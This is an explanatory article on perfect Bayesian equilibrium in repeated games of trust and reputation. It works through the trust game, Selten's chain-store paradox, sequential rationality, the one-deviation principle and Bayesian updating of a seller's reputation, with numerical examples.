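# Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in repeated games with trust and reputation

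## The interaction played once, and what a trust state adds

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a solution concept in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. A solution concept is a test of whether anyone would have reason to abandon a given pattern of behaviour. Economists apply this one where people act in sequence and some of them know things that the others do not, such as whether a seller is honest or whether a firm would gain from a price war. Many of the applications concern repeated dealings, where an action affects both the immediate payoff and how far other people trust the actor next time.

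What repetition and hidden knowledge contribute is easiest to judge against the same interaction without either of them.

### A buyer and a seller who meet once

A buyer can pay a seller in advance or refuse to deal. If the buyer refuses, both get 0. If the buyer trusts the seller and pays, the seller can honour the deal or cheat by keeping the money and sending nothing. Each gets 1 if the seller honours the deal. If the seller cheats, the buyer gets −1 and the seller gets 2. The table lists the buyer's payoff first.

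| | Seller honours | Seller cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer trusts** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Buyer refuses** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The buyer and the seller are the *players*. The numbers are *payoffs*, which measure how much each player values a result. When chance is involved, players compare average payoffs weighted by probability. A *history* is the sequence of actions up to some point in the game. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, define a *strategy* as a rule that assigns an action to every history after which the player has to move, including histories that never occur if the player follows the rule. So the seller has a strategy even when the buyer refuses. This makes sense because the buyer's decision depends on a guess about what the seller would do with the money.

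A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In the trust game, a seller who has the money gets 2 by cheating and 1 by honouring the deal, and so cheats. A buyer who foresees this expects −1 from paying and 0 from refusing, and so refuses. There are many Nash equilibria, because a seller who never gets the money loses nothing by planning to honour the deal with some probability, and the buyer still has no reason to pay if that probability is at most one half. All of them end in refusal. Both players then get 0, though an honoured deal would have given each of them 1. Refusal is the *static benchmark* for this game, meaning the Nash equilibrium of the interaction played once, with trust or reputation held fixed.

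Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, start from the same result in a model of an online marketplace, where no transactions occur without ratings or some other incentive scheme. Real people cooperate more than this result predicts. Arce, in *Taking corporate culture seriously*, credits the trust game to the economist David Kreps and counts it among the famous games because its equilibrium conflicts with how experimental subjects play it.

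Osborne and Rubinstein discuss a similar conflict in the centipede game, where two players take turns choosing to stop or continue, and each choice to continue costs the mover $1 and gives the other player $2. In every Nash equilibrium the first player stops at once, yet people in experiments tend to continue for a while. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest that many are embarrassed to save $1 at a cost of $2 to somebody else, and that people are unsure how their opponent reasons and will risk $1 to find out. A game theorist can build this doubt about the opponent into the model.

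### A seller who may be honest

A *type* is a player's private, lasting characteristic. Suppose sellers come in two types. The opportunistic type has the payoffs in the table. The honest type honours every deal, which makes it a *commitment type*, a type that follows one fixed rule of behaviour. The seller knows its own type, but the buyer knows only the probability p that the seller is honest. The value of p before anybody has acted is the *prior*. At any point, p is the seller's *reputation*, the probability that observers currently assign to the seller being honest.

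Modellers usually handle such ignorance with a method that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. Magazinnik's *Dynamic Games of Incomplete Information* describes how the modeller adds a fictitious first mover called Nature, which draws the type from a known probability distribution and shows the draw to only some players. A player who is unsure which game is being played is then unsure about an earlier move in a single larger game.

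In a single encounter the opportunistic seller still cheats whenever the buyer pays. The buyer's expected payoff from trusting is therefore

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1,

and refusing brings 0. The buyer trusts only if p is at least 1/2, and at exactly 1/2 either choice is as good as the other. With p = 0.4 a buyer who trusts loses 0.2 on average; with p = 0.6 the buyer gains 0.2. The threshold depends on the stakes. In Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's marketplace an honest sale brings each side some amount r smaller than 1 while a cheated buyer still loses 1, so the buyer needs p to reach 1/(1 + r). For r = 0.85 that is about 54 percent.

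The opportunistic seller gets 0 when p is below the threshold and 2 when p is above it. In a one-shot encounter, the buyer decides before the seller acts, so only outside information can change p. The platform in Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's model labels each seller "good" or "bad", with some error, and the buyer combines the label with the known share of honest sellers. Suppose that 40 percent of sellers in the trust game above are honest, which is too few for the buyer to pay without a label. The platform labels 90 percent of the honest sellers "good", but also 30 percent of the opportunistic ones. Out of 100 sellers, 36 honest and 18 opportunistic ones then get the good label. A buyer who sees a good label should put p at 36/54, or two thirds, and pay. A buyer who sees a bad label should put p at 4/46, under 9 percent, and refuse.

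The calculation uses *Bayes' rule*, which revises a probability by comparing how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis and weighting the comparison by the prior. In Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's model, only the buyers use it. The sellers gradually copy whichever type is earning more, without planning ahead. This suits a study of slow changes in attitude but leaves out the seller who behaves well today to be believed tomorrow.

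### A threat that costs nothing to make

The theory of reputation developed around a second game, in which a player benefits from a reputation for toughness. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) describes a monopolist facing a potential entrant. The entrant enters the market or stays out. If it enters, the monopolist either acquiesces and shares the market or fights, for instance with ruinous price cuts. The entrant's payoff comes first in each cell, and a is greater than 1 and b is between 0 and 1.

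| | Monopolist would fight | Monopolist would acquiesce |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant enters** | b − 1, −1 | b, 0 |
| **Entrant stays out** | 0, a | 0, a |

There are two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, the entrant enters and the monopolist acquiesces. The entrant gets b, which is more than the 0 it would get by staying out, and the monopolist gets 0, which is more than the −1 it would get by fighting. In the other, the monopolist plans to fight and the entrant stays out, because entering would give it b − 1, which is negative. The monopolist has no reason to change its plan, since it gets a whenever the entrant stays out.

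This deterrence equilibrium relies on a threat that isn't credible. If the entrant did enter, the monopolist would get 0 from acquiescing and −1 from fighting, so it would acquiesce. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium only because the entrant stays out and the monopolist never has to fight. As Osborne and Rubinstein explain, Nash equilibrium requires a strategy to be optimal only at the start of the game.

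*Subgame perfect equilibrium* closes this gap. It requires each player's strategy to be optimal after every history, including histories that don't occur when everyone follows their strategies. Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1965, according to a biography at Econlib. In a finite game where players see all earlier moves, one can find such equilibria by *backward induction*, which means finding the best choice at the last decision, taking that choice as given at the decision before it, and continuing back to the beginning. In the chain-store game, this method leaves one equilibrium, in which the entrant enters and the incumbent acquiesces. In the trust game, it leaves the equilibrium in which the buyer refuses to trust the seller, who would certainly cheat if trusted.

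Whether the threat is empty depends on timing. If the monopolist could bind itself in advance to fight, say by an irrevocable contract, the table would describe the situation fully and deterrence would make sense. Osborne and Rubinstein make this point about a similar entry game. The threat is empty here because the monopolist can reconsider once the entrant has arrived.

### Why repetition alone does not help

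The single encounter leaves out one possible reason to fight. A monopolist with many markets could take a loss in the early ones to frighten off later rivals. Selten built a game to examine this idea, and *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) describes it. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, each with one local competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter, after seeing everything that happened before. In each town, the chain store earns 5 if the competitor stays out. If the competitor enters, the chain store earns 2 by sharing the market peacefully and 0 by fighting. The competitor earns 1 by staying out, 2 from peaceful entry and 0 from a fight.

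Fighting looks attractive to the chain store. If it shares every market, it earns 20 × 2 = 40. If it instead fights the first seven entrants and this deters the next nine, it has earned 9 × 5 = 45 with four towns still to go. If nobody ever entered, it would earn 100.

Selten's argument works backwards from town 20. The chain store has no later competitor to deter there, so it shares the market and gets 2 rather than fighting and getting 0. The twentieth competitor knows this and enters. Because that competitor enters whatever happened before, the chain store gains nothing by fighting in town 19. It shares the market there too, so the nineteenth competitor also enters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. In the only subgame perfect outcome, all 20 competitors enter and the chain store shares every market, getting 40 in total.

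A competitor who has watched the chain store fight seven times might well hesitate to enter. According to the argument, hesitating would be a mistake, because all the competitors know the chain store's payoffs, know that it is rational, and know that the others know this too. Trockel observes that they can therefore learn nothing from its conduct, and that it cannot persuade them it is a predator because they know it is not.

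The same backward argument applies to the trust game. In the last of ten rounds the seller would cheat, so the buyer refuses. Honouring a deal in round nine would then earn the seller nothing in round ten, so the buyer refuses in round nine too. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, makes the parallel argument for the prisoners' dilemma, in which two players each gain by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating. He also notes that when the game played in each round has several Nash equilibria with different payoffs, a long but finite series can support behaviour that no single round would, because players can reward good conduct by moving to a better equilibrium near the end. The chain-store stage game has two Nash equilibria, but the backward argument still holds because only one of them is subgame perfect.

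Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, used the word "paradox" for the disagreement between plausible behaviour and game-theoretical reasoning. He did not conclude that real firms should share every market, and he thought that explaining the disagreement would need a theory of limited rationality. Kreps and Wilson kept their players fully rational but dropped the assumption that everybody knows the monopolist's payoffs. They showed that even a small chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting keeps nearly all entrants out when the series is long.

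Trockel wanted a solution that does not rely on doubts about payoffs. He had the chain store choose whether to fight or accommodate entry before the competitor decides, and without the competitor seeing the choice, arguing that the choice has no effect unless the competitor enters. Each competitor must then guess what the chain store has already chosen, and deterrence is again an equilibrium. But this change of timing matters more than he suggests, because the chain store in Selten's story responds to an entry it has seen. If it can still revise its choice at that moment, it again compares a payoff of 2 from accommodating with 0 from fighting.

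There is also the option of removing the last round, which leaves backward induction without a place to begin. Payoffs then form an endless stream, and to add them up an analyst uses a *discount factor* β between 0 and 1, the weight on next period's payoff relative to this period's. A payoff of 2 next period counts as 2β today, a payoff of 2 the period after as 2β², and so on. With β = 0.9, earning 1 in every period from now on is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A β close to 1 describes a patient player, or one who expects the relationship to last. (Mailath, like many economists, writes δ for this weight.)

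### Three different things under one name

Hidden types and endless repetition both give a seller reasons to behave well. Writers use "trust" and "reputation" for both, and also for numerical scores in computer models, although the mathematics differs in each case. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, proposes using "reputation" when people believe that somebody *is* something and "trust" when they expect somebody to *do* something. His distinction covers beliefs and repeated-game conduct, but scores need a separate category.

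The **belief about a hidden type** is p. Observers update it by Bayes' rule, using what they have seen and what they think each type would have done, so the same act can shift p a great deal in one equilibrium and not at all in another. The buyer uses p to judge how likely they are to be cheated, but p does not enter payoffs directly, so a cheated buyer loses 1 whatever p was.

A trust state can be a **public record** that summarizes past actions, such as whether the seller has ever cheated. All payoffs are known in this case, and the record neither affects them nor gives any information about the seller's character. It matters only because players' strategies depend on it, for instance when buyers stop buying for good after the seller cheats once.

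*Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2025) gives each organisation in a partnership a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of its partners. The score follows a formula set in advance, whatever strategies the players use. It rises when the partner does more than a baseline and falls, typically about three times as fast, when the partner does less. The score also enters the payoff function, so the same pair of actions can be worth more between partners who trust each other than between partners who do not.

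Mailath gives an example in which a record of past conduct does little to determine how players behave. In every period, a firm chooses high or low effort and each customer chooses an expensive or a cheap product. If the firm is patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which it always chooses high effort, because customers would switch to the cheap product if it ever slacked. In another equilibrium of the same game, the firm always chooses low effort and customers always buy the cheap product. One could say that the firm in the first equilibrium is maintaining its reputation, but Mailath remarks that this is an interpretation of the equilibrium and adds nothing to the analysis. Adding a hidden type restricts which equilibria are possible, because it links past conduct to future expectations.

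A single number, such as an online seller's star rating, can play any of these roles. The rating is evidence about the seller's type if buyers are unsure whether the seller is honest. It is a public record if buyers already know what the seller is like and refuse to deal with anyone rated below four stars. It is a score that directly affects payoffs if the platform charges low-rated sellers a higher commission. We need to know which role the rating plays before asking what an equilibrium looks like. Pant and Yu, for instance, name perfect Bayesian equilibrium as their solution concept, but the ingredients they list for their game are players, actions, scores, formulas and payoffs, with no hidden type.

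### The two conditions in plain words

Subgame perfection is hard to apply when players' types are hidden. Testing a strategy at a later point means treating the rest of the game as a game in its own right, and players who do not know one another's types cannot tell which game that is. Manea (2010) writes in *Game Theory* that in games of this kind the refinement from Nash to subgame perfect equilibrium "has no bite".

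Magazinnik illustrates the problem with a naval attack. An attacker sends a small fleet, a large fleet or none, and the defender of an island can see that ships are coming but not how many. Even if the defender does better by giving way to either fleet, there is a Nash equilibrium in which the attacker stays home for fear of resistance. The threat to resist is as empty as the monopolist's, but subgame perfection does not remove it, because the defender's decision does not begin a subgame.

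The remedy is to make beliefs part of the equilibrium. An *assessment* consists of a strategy for every player and a belief at every point where a player moves, which assigns a probability to each possible history of play up to that point. An assessment is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium if it meets two conditions. *Sequential rationality* requires each player's strategy to be optimal from every point where that player may move, given the beliefs held there and the other players' strategies. *Belief consistency* requires the beliefs to follow from the prior and the equilibrium strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. In the naval example, resistance is not worthwhile under any belief about the size of the fleet, so sequential rationality rules out the empty threat.

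The single trust encounter meets both conditions almost automatically. The buyer moves before seeing the seller do anything, so the buyer's belief is the prior p. The opportunistic seller cheats if it gets the money, and the buyer pays when p is above 1/2 and refuses when it is below. A second encounter makes the problem harder because the buyer has now seen the seller act and has to interpret that act given each type's strategy. An opportunistic seller deciding whether to cheat in the first encounter has to anticipate that interpretation. The right strategies and beliefs therefore depend on each other, and an analyst has to find them together.

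Bayes' rule does not apply to *off-path* events, which have probability zero if everyone follows the equilibrium, because it would require dividing by zero. In the most basic version of the concept, players may believe anything after such an event, as long as they act sensibly on what they believe. Other versions add restrictions, for example that two observers should reach the same belief about a third player. Manea finds no single clear definition in the literature and prefers *sequential equilibrium*, a stricter concept from Kreps and Wilson. Its off-path beliefs come from supposing that every player makes every possible mistake with a tiny probability.

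## Sequential rationality: choosing well when today's action changes tomorrow's trust

A seller who has just received a buyer's money has to weigh the gain from cheating now against the losses in later dealings. Kreps and Wilson write in *Sequential Equilibria* (1982) that under sequential rationality, "every decision must be part of an optimal strategy" for the rest of the game.

### The condition written out

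Write h for a history, θ for a player's type and u(t) for the player's payoff in period t. An assessment is sequentially rational if, for every player, every type θ and every history h after which the player may have to move in period t, the player's strategy gives the largest possible value of

E[u(t) + β u(t+1) + β² u(t+2) + … | h, θ].

The expectation E averages over whatever the player does not know, using the player's beliefs at h, the other players' strategies, and the strategy the player would follow from h onward. Payoffs from before period t do not appear because the player can no longer change them. We do not test the honest seller for sequential rationality because the model fixes its behaviour.

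A player deciding what to do takes the other players' strategies as fixed, but their actions can still change in response to hers. Suppose a buyer's strategy is to pay only a seller who has never cheated. A seller thinking of cheating takes that strategy as given and predicts that the buyer will refuse to pay her afterwards. Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part II*, add that a player who sees an unexpected move revises her beliefs about what happened earlier, but still predicts that the others will follow the same strategies from then on. Sequential rationality therefore requires each player to predict the others' strategies correctly as well as choose sensibly, and Battigalli (2026), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, calls the condition's usual name misleading and prefers "continuation equilibrium".

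Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement. For games with hidden types, it becomes *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, which *Multistage Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* (Battigalli, 2026) defines as a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player picks, before play starts, a complete plan for every type they might turn out to be. Tavafoghi and colleagues point out that this amounts to imposing the condition above only in the first period.

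The difference matters because a player's expected payoff at the start is a sum over histories, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. A bad choice after a history with zero probability does not lower that sum. In *Sequential Games*, Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito (2026) use this sum to prove that, in games where an informed player moves once and an uninformed player responds, every perfect Bayesian equilibrium is also a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The reverse does not hold, because perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires the best choice after every history, while Bayesian Nash equilibrium requires it only after histories with positive probability.

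Suppose a seller in the trust game meets two buyers, one after the other, with p = 0.4 and β = 0.9, and the second buyer sees what happened to the first. The opportunist plans to cheat both buyers, the first buyer refuses to pay, and the second pays only after seeing an honoured deal. These plans form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The first buyer would lose 0.2 on average by paying, the second sees no honoured deal and so refuses, and the opportunist gets 0 under any plan because neither buyer pays.

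But suppose the first buyer did pay. If the opportunist cheated, he would earn 2 and the second buyer would refuse to pay. If he honoured the deal, he would earn 1 now and, since the second buyer would then pay, 2 in the next period, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Planning to cheat the first buyer is therefore a mistake, but the Nash test does not rule it out because the first buyer never pays.

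### This period's payoff and the next reputation

The discounted sum runs over many periods, but it splits into two parts, this period's payoff and everything after it. Let p(H) be the reputation the seller will have after honouring a deal and p(C) the reputation after cheating, both of which buyers work out by Bayes' rule. Let V(p) be the *continuation value*, the opportunist's expected discounted payoff from the next period onward if it enters that period with reputation p. An opportunist who has the buyer's money then gets

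- 1 + βV(p(H)) from honouring the deal,
- 2 + βV(p(C)) from cheating.

The continuation value has the same structure one period later. If s(p) is the probability that next period's buyer pays a seller with reputation p, then

V(p) = s(p) × max{1 + βV⁺(p(H)), 2 + βV⁺(p(C))} + (1 − s(p)) × βV⁺(p),

where V⁺ is the continuation value one period further on, and p(H) and p(C) now start from the reputation p at that date. The final term covers a refusal, after which nobody has learned anything and the seller carries the same reputation forward. If the game has a last period, V is zero there, and an analyst can work backwards from that point.

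A static best response keeps the 1 and the 2 and drops the terms with β. Cheating then always wins. This is the right answer in the last period, and also when later buyers will never find out what the seller did, because p(H) and p(C) are then the same number. In other periods the opportunist honours the deal only if

2 − 1 ≤ β[V(p(H)) − V(p(C))].

The left side is the one-period gain from cheating, and the right side is the discounted loss in continuation value. A large drop in reputation can be harmless if it leaves the continuation value unchanged. With one encounter left, a buyer pays if p is above 1/2 and refuses if it is below, so V is 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. The seller then loses nothing if reputation falls from 0.9 to 0.6, but loses 2β if it falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

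The seller cannot choose p(H) and p(C), because they depend on what buyers expect an opportunist to do. A seller who secretly departs from that expectation does not change how buyers interpret the result. For the same reason, an analyst usually has to solve the recursive equation and the beliefs together. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015) show in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* that when actions reveal no useful private information, the analyst can instead work out the beliefs first and then find the strategies by backward induction.

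Dilmé and Kolb (2026), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, build the same kind of equation for the chain-store game, adding a noisy public signal about the monopolist's type at the end of each period. (Their δ is the β used here.) They define the monopolist's continuation value for each full history of entries, fights and signals, and show that in equilibrium it depends on the current reputation and the date, except at one borderline reputation in each period. Because the signal is random, a monopolist deciding whether to fight averages the continuation value over the signals that may follow. It fights if fighting raises the discounted average by more than x, the cost of a fight, and acquiesces if the increase is smaller than x.

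The most a monopolist can gain from fighting is the value of deterring all entry from the next period on. If it earns v in each period without entry, that value is βv/(1 − β) today. For v = 1 and β = 0.9 this is 9, so a monopolist would never fight if fighting cost more than that. The actual reward is usually smaller, because signals about a normal monopolist tend to erode its reputation.

### Checking one departure at a time

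The condition requires comparing whole strategies, and there are many. In the trust game played three times, the opportunist might have to act at 13 points: one in the first round, three in the second (after a refusal, an honoured deal or a cheated buyer) and nine in the third. With two actions available at each point, the opportunist has 2¹³ = 8,192 strategies without randomisation.

The *one-deviation principle* reduces the work to 13 comparisons. Each one tests whether changing the action at a single point, with the rest of the strategy fixed, raises the player's payoff. If no single change does, no combination of changes does either. Ray's *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* credits this result to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming, the mathematics of a single decision-maker planning over time. The result carries over to games because each player faces an ordinary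 planning problem once the other players' strategies are given.

Ray's proof works by contradiction. Suppose that no single departure from a strategy is profitable, but that some plan departing from it many times does better. When players discount the future, departures in the very distant future hardly matter. If β = 0.9 and no period's payoff exceeds 2, everything after the hundredth period adds at most about 0.0005 to today's value. So a finite number of departures must already bring a gain. After the last of these, the plan returns to the original strategy, so the last one is a single departure and undoing it loses nothing. The same argument removes the departure before it, and so on until only one is left. That departure must still be profitable, which contradicts the assumption.

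The proof evaluates the last departure from the point where it happens and then applies the result at an earlier point. With hidden types, this works only if the beliefs at the two points are consistent with each other. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito give an example in which they are not. A player sees an opponent, who is either type A or type B, make a move that the player had thought impossible. The player can then stop and get 1, or continue and bet on the opponent's type, getting 2 for a correct bet and 0 for a wrong one. The opponent does not move again before the bet.

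Suppose the player gives type A a probability of 0.3 before deciding whether to continue, but 0.7 afterwards. After continuing, the player would bet on A, which then seems worth 1.4. At the first decision, that bet is worth only 0.6, so the player stops, which is worth 1. Given the player's beliefs at each decision, changing that action alone would not help. But judged from the first decision, continuing and betting on B would be worth 1.4. Checking one change at a time does not reveal this improvement, because it requires changing both actions.

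The jump from 0.3 to 0.7 is the fault, because the player learned nothing in between except their own decision to continue. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito rule out such jumps by requiring a player's beliefs about others to respond only to what the others do, and to follow Bayes' rule from every history onward, even after a surprise. They prove that the single check and the full condition are equivalent under these requirements. They consider some textbook versions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium seriously flawed for lacking them. A version that applies Bayes' rule only along the equilibrium path would accept the jump, since the whole episode follows an event of probability zero.

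Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth, in *The One-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality*, showed that a weak consistency condition is enough for the principle to hold for both sequential and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, later required only that players stick to the same plan and update correctly from each of their moves to the next, wherever conditional probability gives an answer. Watson defines sequential rationality by single deviations, and his theorem shows that under this minimal condition, if no single deviation benefits a player, no series of deviations does either.

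Pant and Yu's definition in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025) also tests one action at a time. After every history, each actor chooses the current action that maximises its expected discounted utility, while a formula updates the trust scores. The actors hold no beliefs about hidden types, so the definition doesn't need to rule out arbitrary changes in those beliefs. If payoffs are bounded and each actor then follows its own strategy, discounting is enough to make testing single actions equivalent to testing whole strategies.

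### The trust game with two buyers

With two rounds and a new buyer in each, we can solve the seller's problem completely. Suppose p starts below 1/2 and the first buyer has paid. We take as given that cheating reveals the opportunist, which lowers p to 0, and that honouring the deal raises p to exactly 1/2. The second buyer therefore refuses if the seller cheated, and is indifferent between paying and refusing if the seller honoured the deal.

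In the second round there is no future to protect, and an opportunist who receives the money cheats and gets 2. Let s be the probability that the second buyer pays after seeing the first deal honoured. The continuation value is then 2s after honouring and 0 after cheating. In the first round, the opportunist gets 1 + 2βs by honouring and 2 by cheating. The two are equal when

s = 1/(2β).

With β = 0.9 the second buyer has to pay about 56 percent of the time, and with β = 0.6 about 83 percent. By the one-deviation principle, the opportunist needs only these comparisons and does not have to separately examine a plan such as cheating the first buyer and honouring the second.

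For β above 1/2, the equilibrium requires an opportunistic seller to be indifferent between honouring the first deal and cheating. If s were higher, every opportunist would honour the first deal. The second buyer would then learn nothing from an honoured deal, p would stay below 1/2, and the buyer would refuse. If s were lower, every opportunist would cheat. An honoured deal would then prove that the seller was honest, and the second buyer would certainly pay. Either way, the second buyer's behaviour would contradict the assumed value of s.

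Oddly, the second buyer pays less often when the seller is more patient. A more patient seller values a future sale more, so a smaller chance of one is enough to balance the temptation to cheat. The second buyer has no personal reason to pay with probability 1/(2β), since at p = 1/2 every probability of paying gives the same expected payoff of 0. The equilibrium uses that probability because it makes the seller indifferent between cheating and not cheating, and it is fair to doubt that real buyers randomise so precisely.

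When β is below 1/2, the formula would require a probability above 1, which is impossible. Even a second buyer who was certain to pay would add only 2β to the value of honouring the deal, less than the 1 that the seller gives up. The opportunist therefore cheats in the first round, as in the one-shot game.

### Buyers who do not come back

Each buyer in this example deals once and leaves. Economists call such players *short-lived* and the seller, who stays for both rounds, *long-lived*. Sequential rationality applies to both, but a short-lived buyer has no continuation value, so she compares only payoffs within the current period and pays if the chance of honest treatment is above 1/2. The entrants in Dilmé and Kolb's model are also short-lived. Each weighs the gain from an uncontested entry against the loss from a fight, and none will accept an expected loss to expose a weak monopolist for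 the benefit of later entrants.

A buyer who returns may accept such a loss. Let β = 0.4, so the opportunist cheats in the first round, and let p = 0.45. A short-lived first buyer expects 2 × 0.45 − 1 = −0.1 from paying, and so refuses. Now suppose the same person is the buyer in both rounds. Paying in the first round still costs 0.1 on average, but it reveals the seller's type. With probability 0.45 the seller is honest and the buyer can safely pay again, which is worth 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 today. If the seller cheats, the buyer refuses in the second round and loses nothing more. The total is −0.1 + 0.18 = 0.08, so the long-lived buyer pays.

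With separate buyers, the first would have to give up some payoff to learn the seller's type and the second would benefit, so the type stays hidden. A long-lived buyer also carries beliefs about the seller from one decision to the next, so the one-deviation principle in the trust game requires this buyer to update them properly. The requirement doesn't matter for the seller, who knows everyone's type, or for a short-lived buyer, who decides only once.

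## Consistent beliefs: how an observed action moves a reputation

An opportunist who holds a buyer's money compares p(H), the reputation that follows an honoured deal, with p(C), the reputation that follows cheating. Belief consistency determines both numbers. Under Bayes' rule,

new p = p × Pr(action | honest) / [p × Pr(action | honest) + (1 − p) × Pr(action | opportunist)].

The numerator is the probability that the seller is honest and takes the observed action. The denominator is the total probability of that action, whichever type takes it. In the trust game an honest seller always honours the deal. If an opportunist honours it with probability q, the rule becomes

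p(H) = p / [p + (1 − p)q] and p(C) = 0.

The second equation applies only when q is below 1. If opportunists always honoured the deal too, cheating would be off-path and Bayes' rule would not determine the belief that follows it.

### One honoured deal at p = 0.3

Suppose that 30 of every 100 sellers are honest, and a buyer sees one of the 100 honour a deal. If all 70 opportunists honour their deals, 30 of the 100 honoured deals come from honest sellers, and p stays at 0.3. If no opportunists honour their deals, every honoured deal comes from an honest seller, and p rises to 1. If 30 of the 70 opportunists honour their deals, so that q = 3/7, half of the 60 honoured deals come from honest sellers, and p rises to 0.5.

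What the buyer infers from the same act depends on q, which is part of the opportunist's strategy. An analyst therefore can't first write down how reputation moves and then look for the best strategies, but has to solve for both together.

Cabral describes a simpler model in which this difficulty does not arise. A good seller's product works with a fixed probability, a bad seller's works with a lower one, and neither seller can change these probabilities. If they are 0.9 and 0.6, a working product moves a reputation of 0.3 to 0.39 and a faulty one moves it to about 0.10, regardless of anyone's strategy. Once sellers can choose how hard to try, the probabilities depend on their choices, and so do the changes in reputation.

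A long record of good conduct can provide almost no evidence of a player's type. Mailath gives an example with three kinds of firm: a normal one, one that always makes a high effort and one that always makes a low effort. In one equilibrium, the normal firm also always makes a high effort. If the prior probabilities are 80, 10 and 10 percent, the first high effort rules out the low-effort type and raises the probability of the committed high-effort type from 10 to 11 percent. Further years of high effort leave it at 11 percent because the two remaining types behave identically.

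Good conduct is strong evidence of honesty when observers expected an opportunist to misbehave. If an opportunist honours a deal with probability q, each honoured deal multiplies the odds that the seller is honest by 1/q. When q is at most one half, each honoured deal at least doubles the odds, and ten in a row raise the probability that the seller is honest from 1 in 1,000 to more than one half. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) apply this reasoning to a patient player who makes promises. In any equilibrium, observers can expect a broken promise with high probability and then see the player keep it only a limited number of times.

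### The two-period trust game solved

We can now complete the game with two rounds and a new buyer in each. Let β be above 1/2 and let p lie between 1/4 and 1/2. The seller's incentives required the second buyer to pay with probability 1/(2β) after an honoured deal, which she is willing to do only if her belief is exactly 1/2. The opportunist's behaviour has to produce that belief. Setting p(H) equal to 1/2 gives (1 − p)q = p, or

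q = p/(1 − p).

In other words, the number of opportunists who honour the first deal equals the number of honest sellers. The whole assessment is as follows.

- The first buyer pays.
- The opportunist honours the first deal with probability p/(1 − p) and cheats in the second round whenever he gets the money.
- The second buyer pays with probability 1/(2β) after an honoured deal. She refuses if the seller cheated or if the first buyer refused.
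- The seller's reputation is 1/2 after an honoured deal, 0 after cheating, and still p after a refusal, which reveals nothing about him.

With p = 0.3 and β = 0.9, the opportunist honours the first deal with probability 3/7, about 43 percent, and the second buyer pays with probability 5/9. We can confirm that this is an equilibrium by working backward from the end of the game.

In the second round the opportunist cheats, as in the one-shot game. A second buyer who has seen an honoured deal is indifferent between paying and refusing, so paying 5/9 of the time is optimal for her. She refuses if she has seen cheating, because she would lose 1 by paying, and also if the first buyer refused, because she would then lose 0.4 on average.

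In the first round, honouring and cheating are each worth 2 to the opportunist, so randomising is optimal. The first deal is honoured with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, so paying earns the first buyer 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is better than refusing. The beliefs are consistent because half of the sellers who honour the first deal are honest and all who cheat are opportunists. Kreps and Wilson verify their equilibrium of the chain-store game with the same two checks, first the beliefs and then the incentives, and their weak monopolist also randomises.

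In the static benchmark, a buyer facing p = 0.3 refuses because paying would lose her 0.4 on average. The first buyer here has the same belief and payoffs and also cares only about her own round, but she pays because some opportunists will behave well to get a later sale. Her expected gain is 2p − (1 − 2p) = 4p − 1, which is positive when p is above 1/4. The second round therefore lowers her threshold for trusting from 1/2 to 1/4. Below 1/4 she refuses, the second buyer learns nothing, and no trade takes place.

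The threshold of 1/4 does not depend on β as long as β exceeds 1/2. The opportunist's probability of honouring in the first round depends on what the second buyer needs to believe, so greater patience does not change it. Greater patience does change how often the second buyer pays, because that depends on what the opportunist needs to earn.

The second round mostly benefits people other than the second buyer, who earns 0 on average, the same as she would get by refusing everyone. The first buyer gains 0.2 and the opportunist earns 2, whereas both would get nothing in the one-shot outcome. If honest sellers have the payoffs in the table, an honest seller earns 1 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1.5, which is less than the opportunist earns by imitating him only some of the time.

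### Strategies and beliefs as a fixed point

In the trust game, strategies and beliefs constrain each other. The table shows what an opportunist would do for each value of q that the second buyer might expect, keeping p = 0.3 and β = 0.9.

| Expected q | Reputation after honouring | Second buyer's response | Opportunist's best choice in round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | pays | honour |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | pays | honour |
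| 3/7 | 0.5 | any probability of paying | either, if she pays 5/9 of the time |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | refuses | cheat |
| 1 | 0.3 | refuses | cheat |

The buyer's expectation can be correct only in the middle row, where q = 3/7. In every other row, the opportunist's best choice contradicts it. The value q = 3/7 is a *fixed point*, meaning that expecting this behaviour leads to it.

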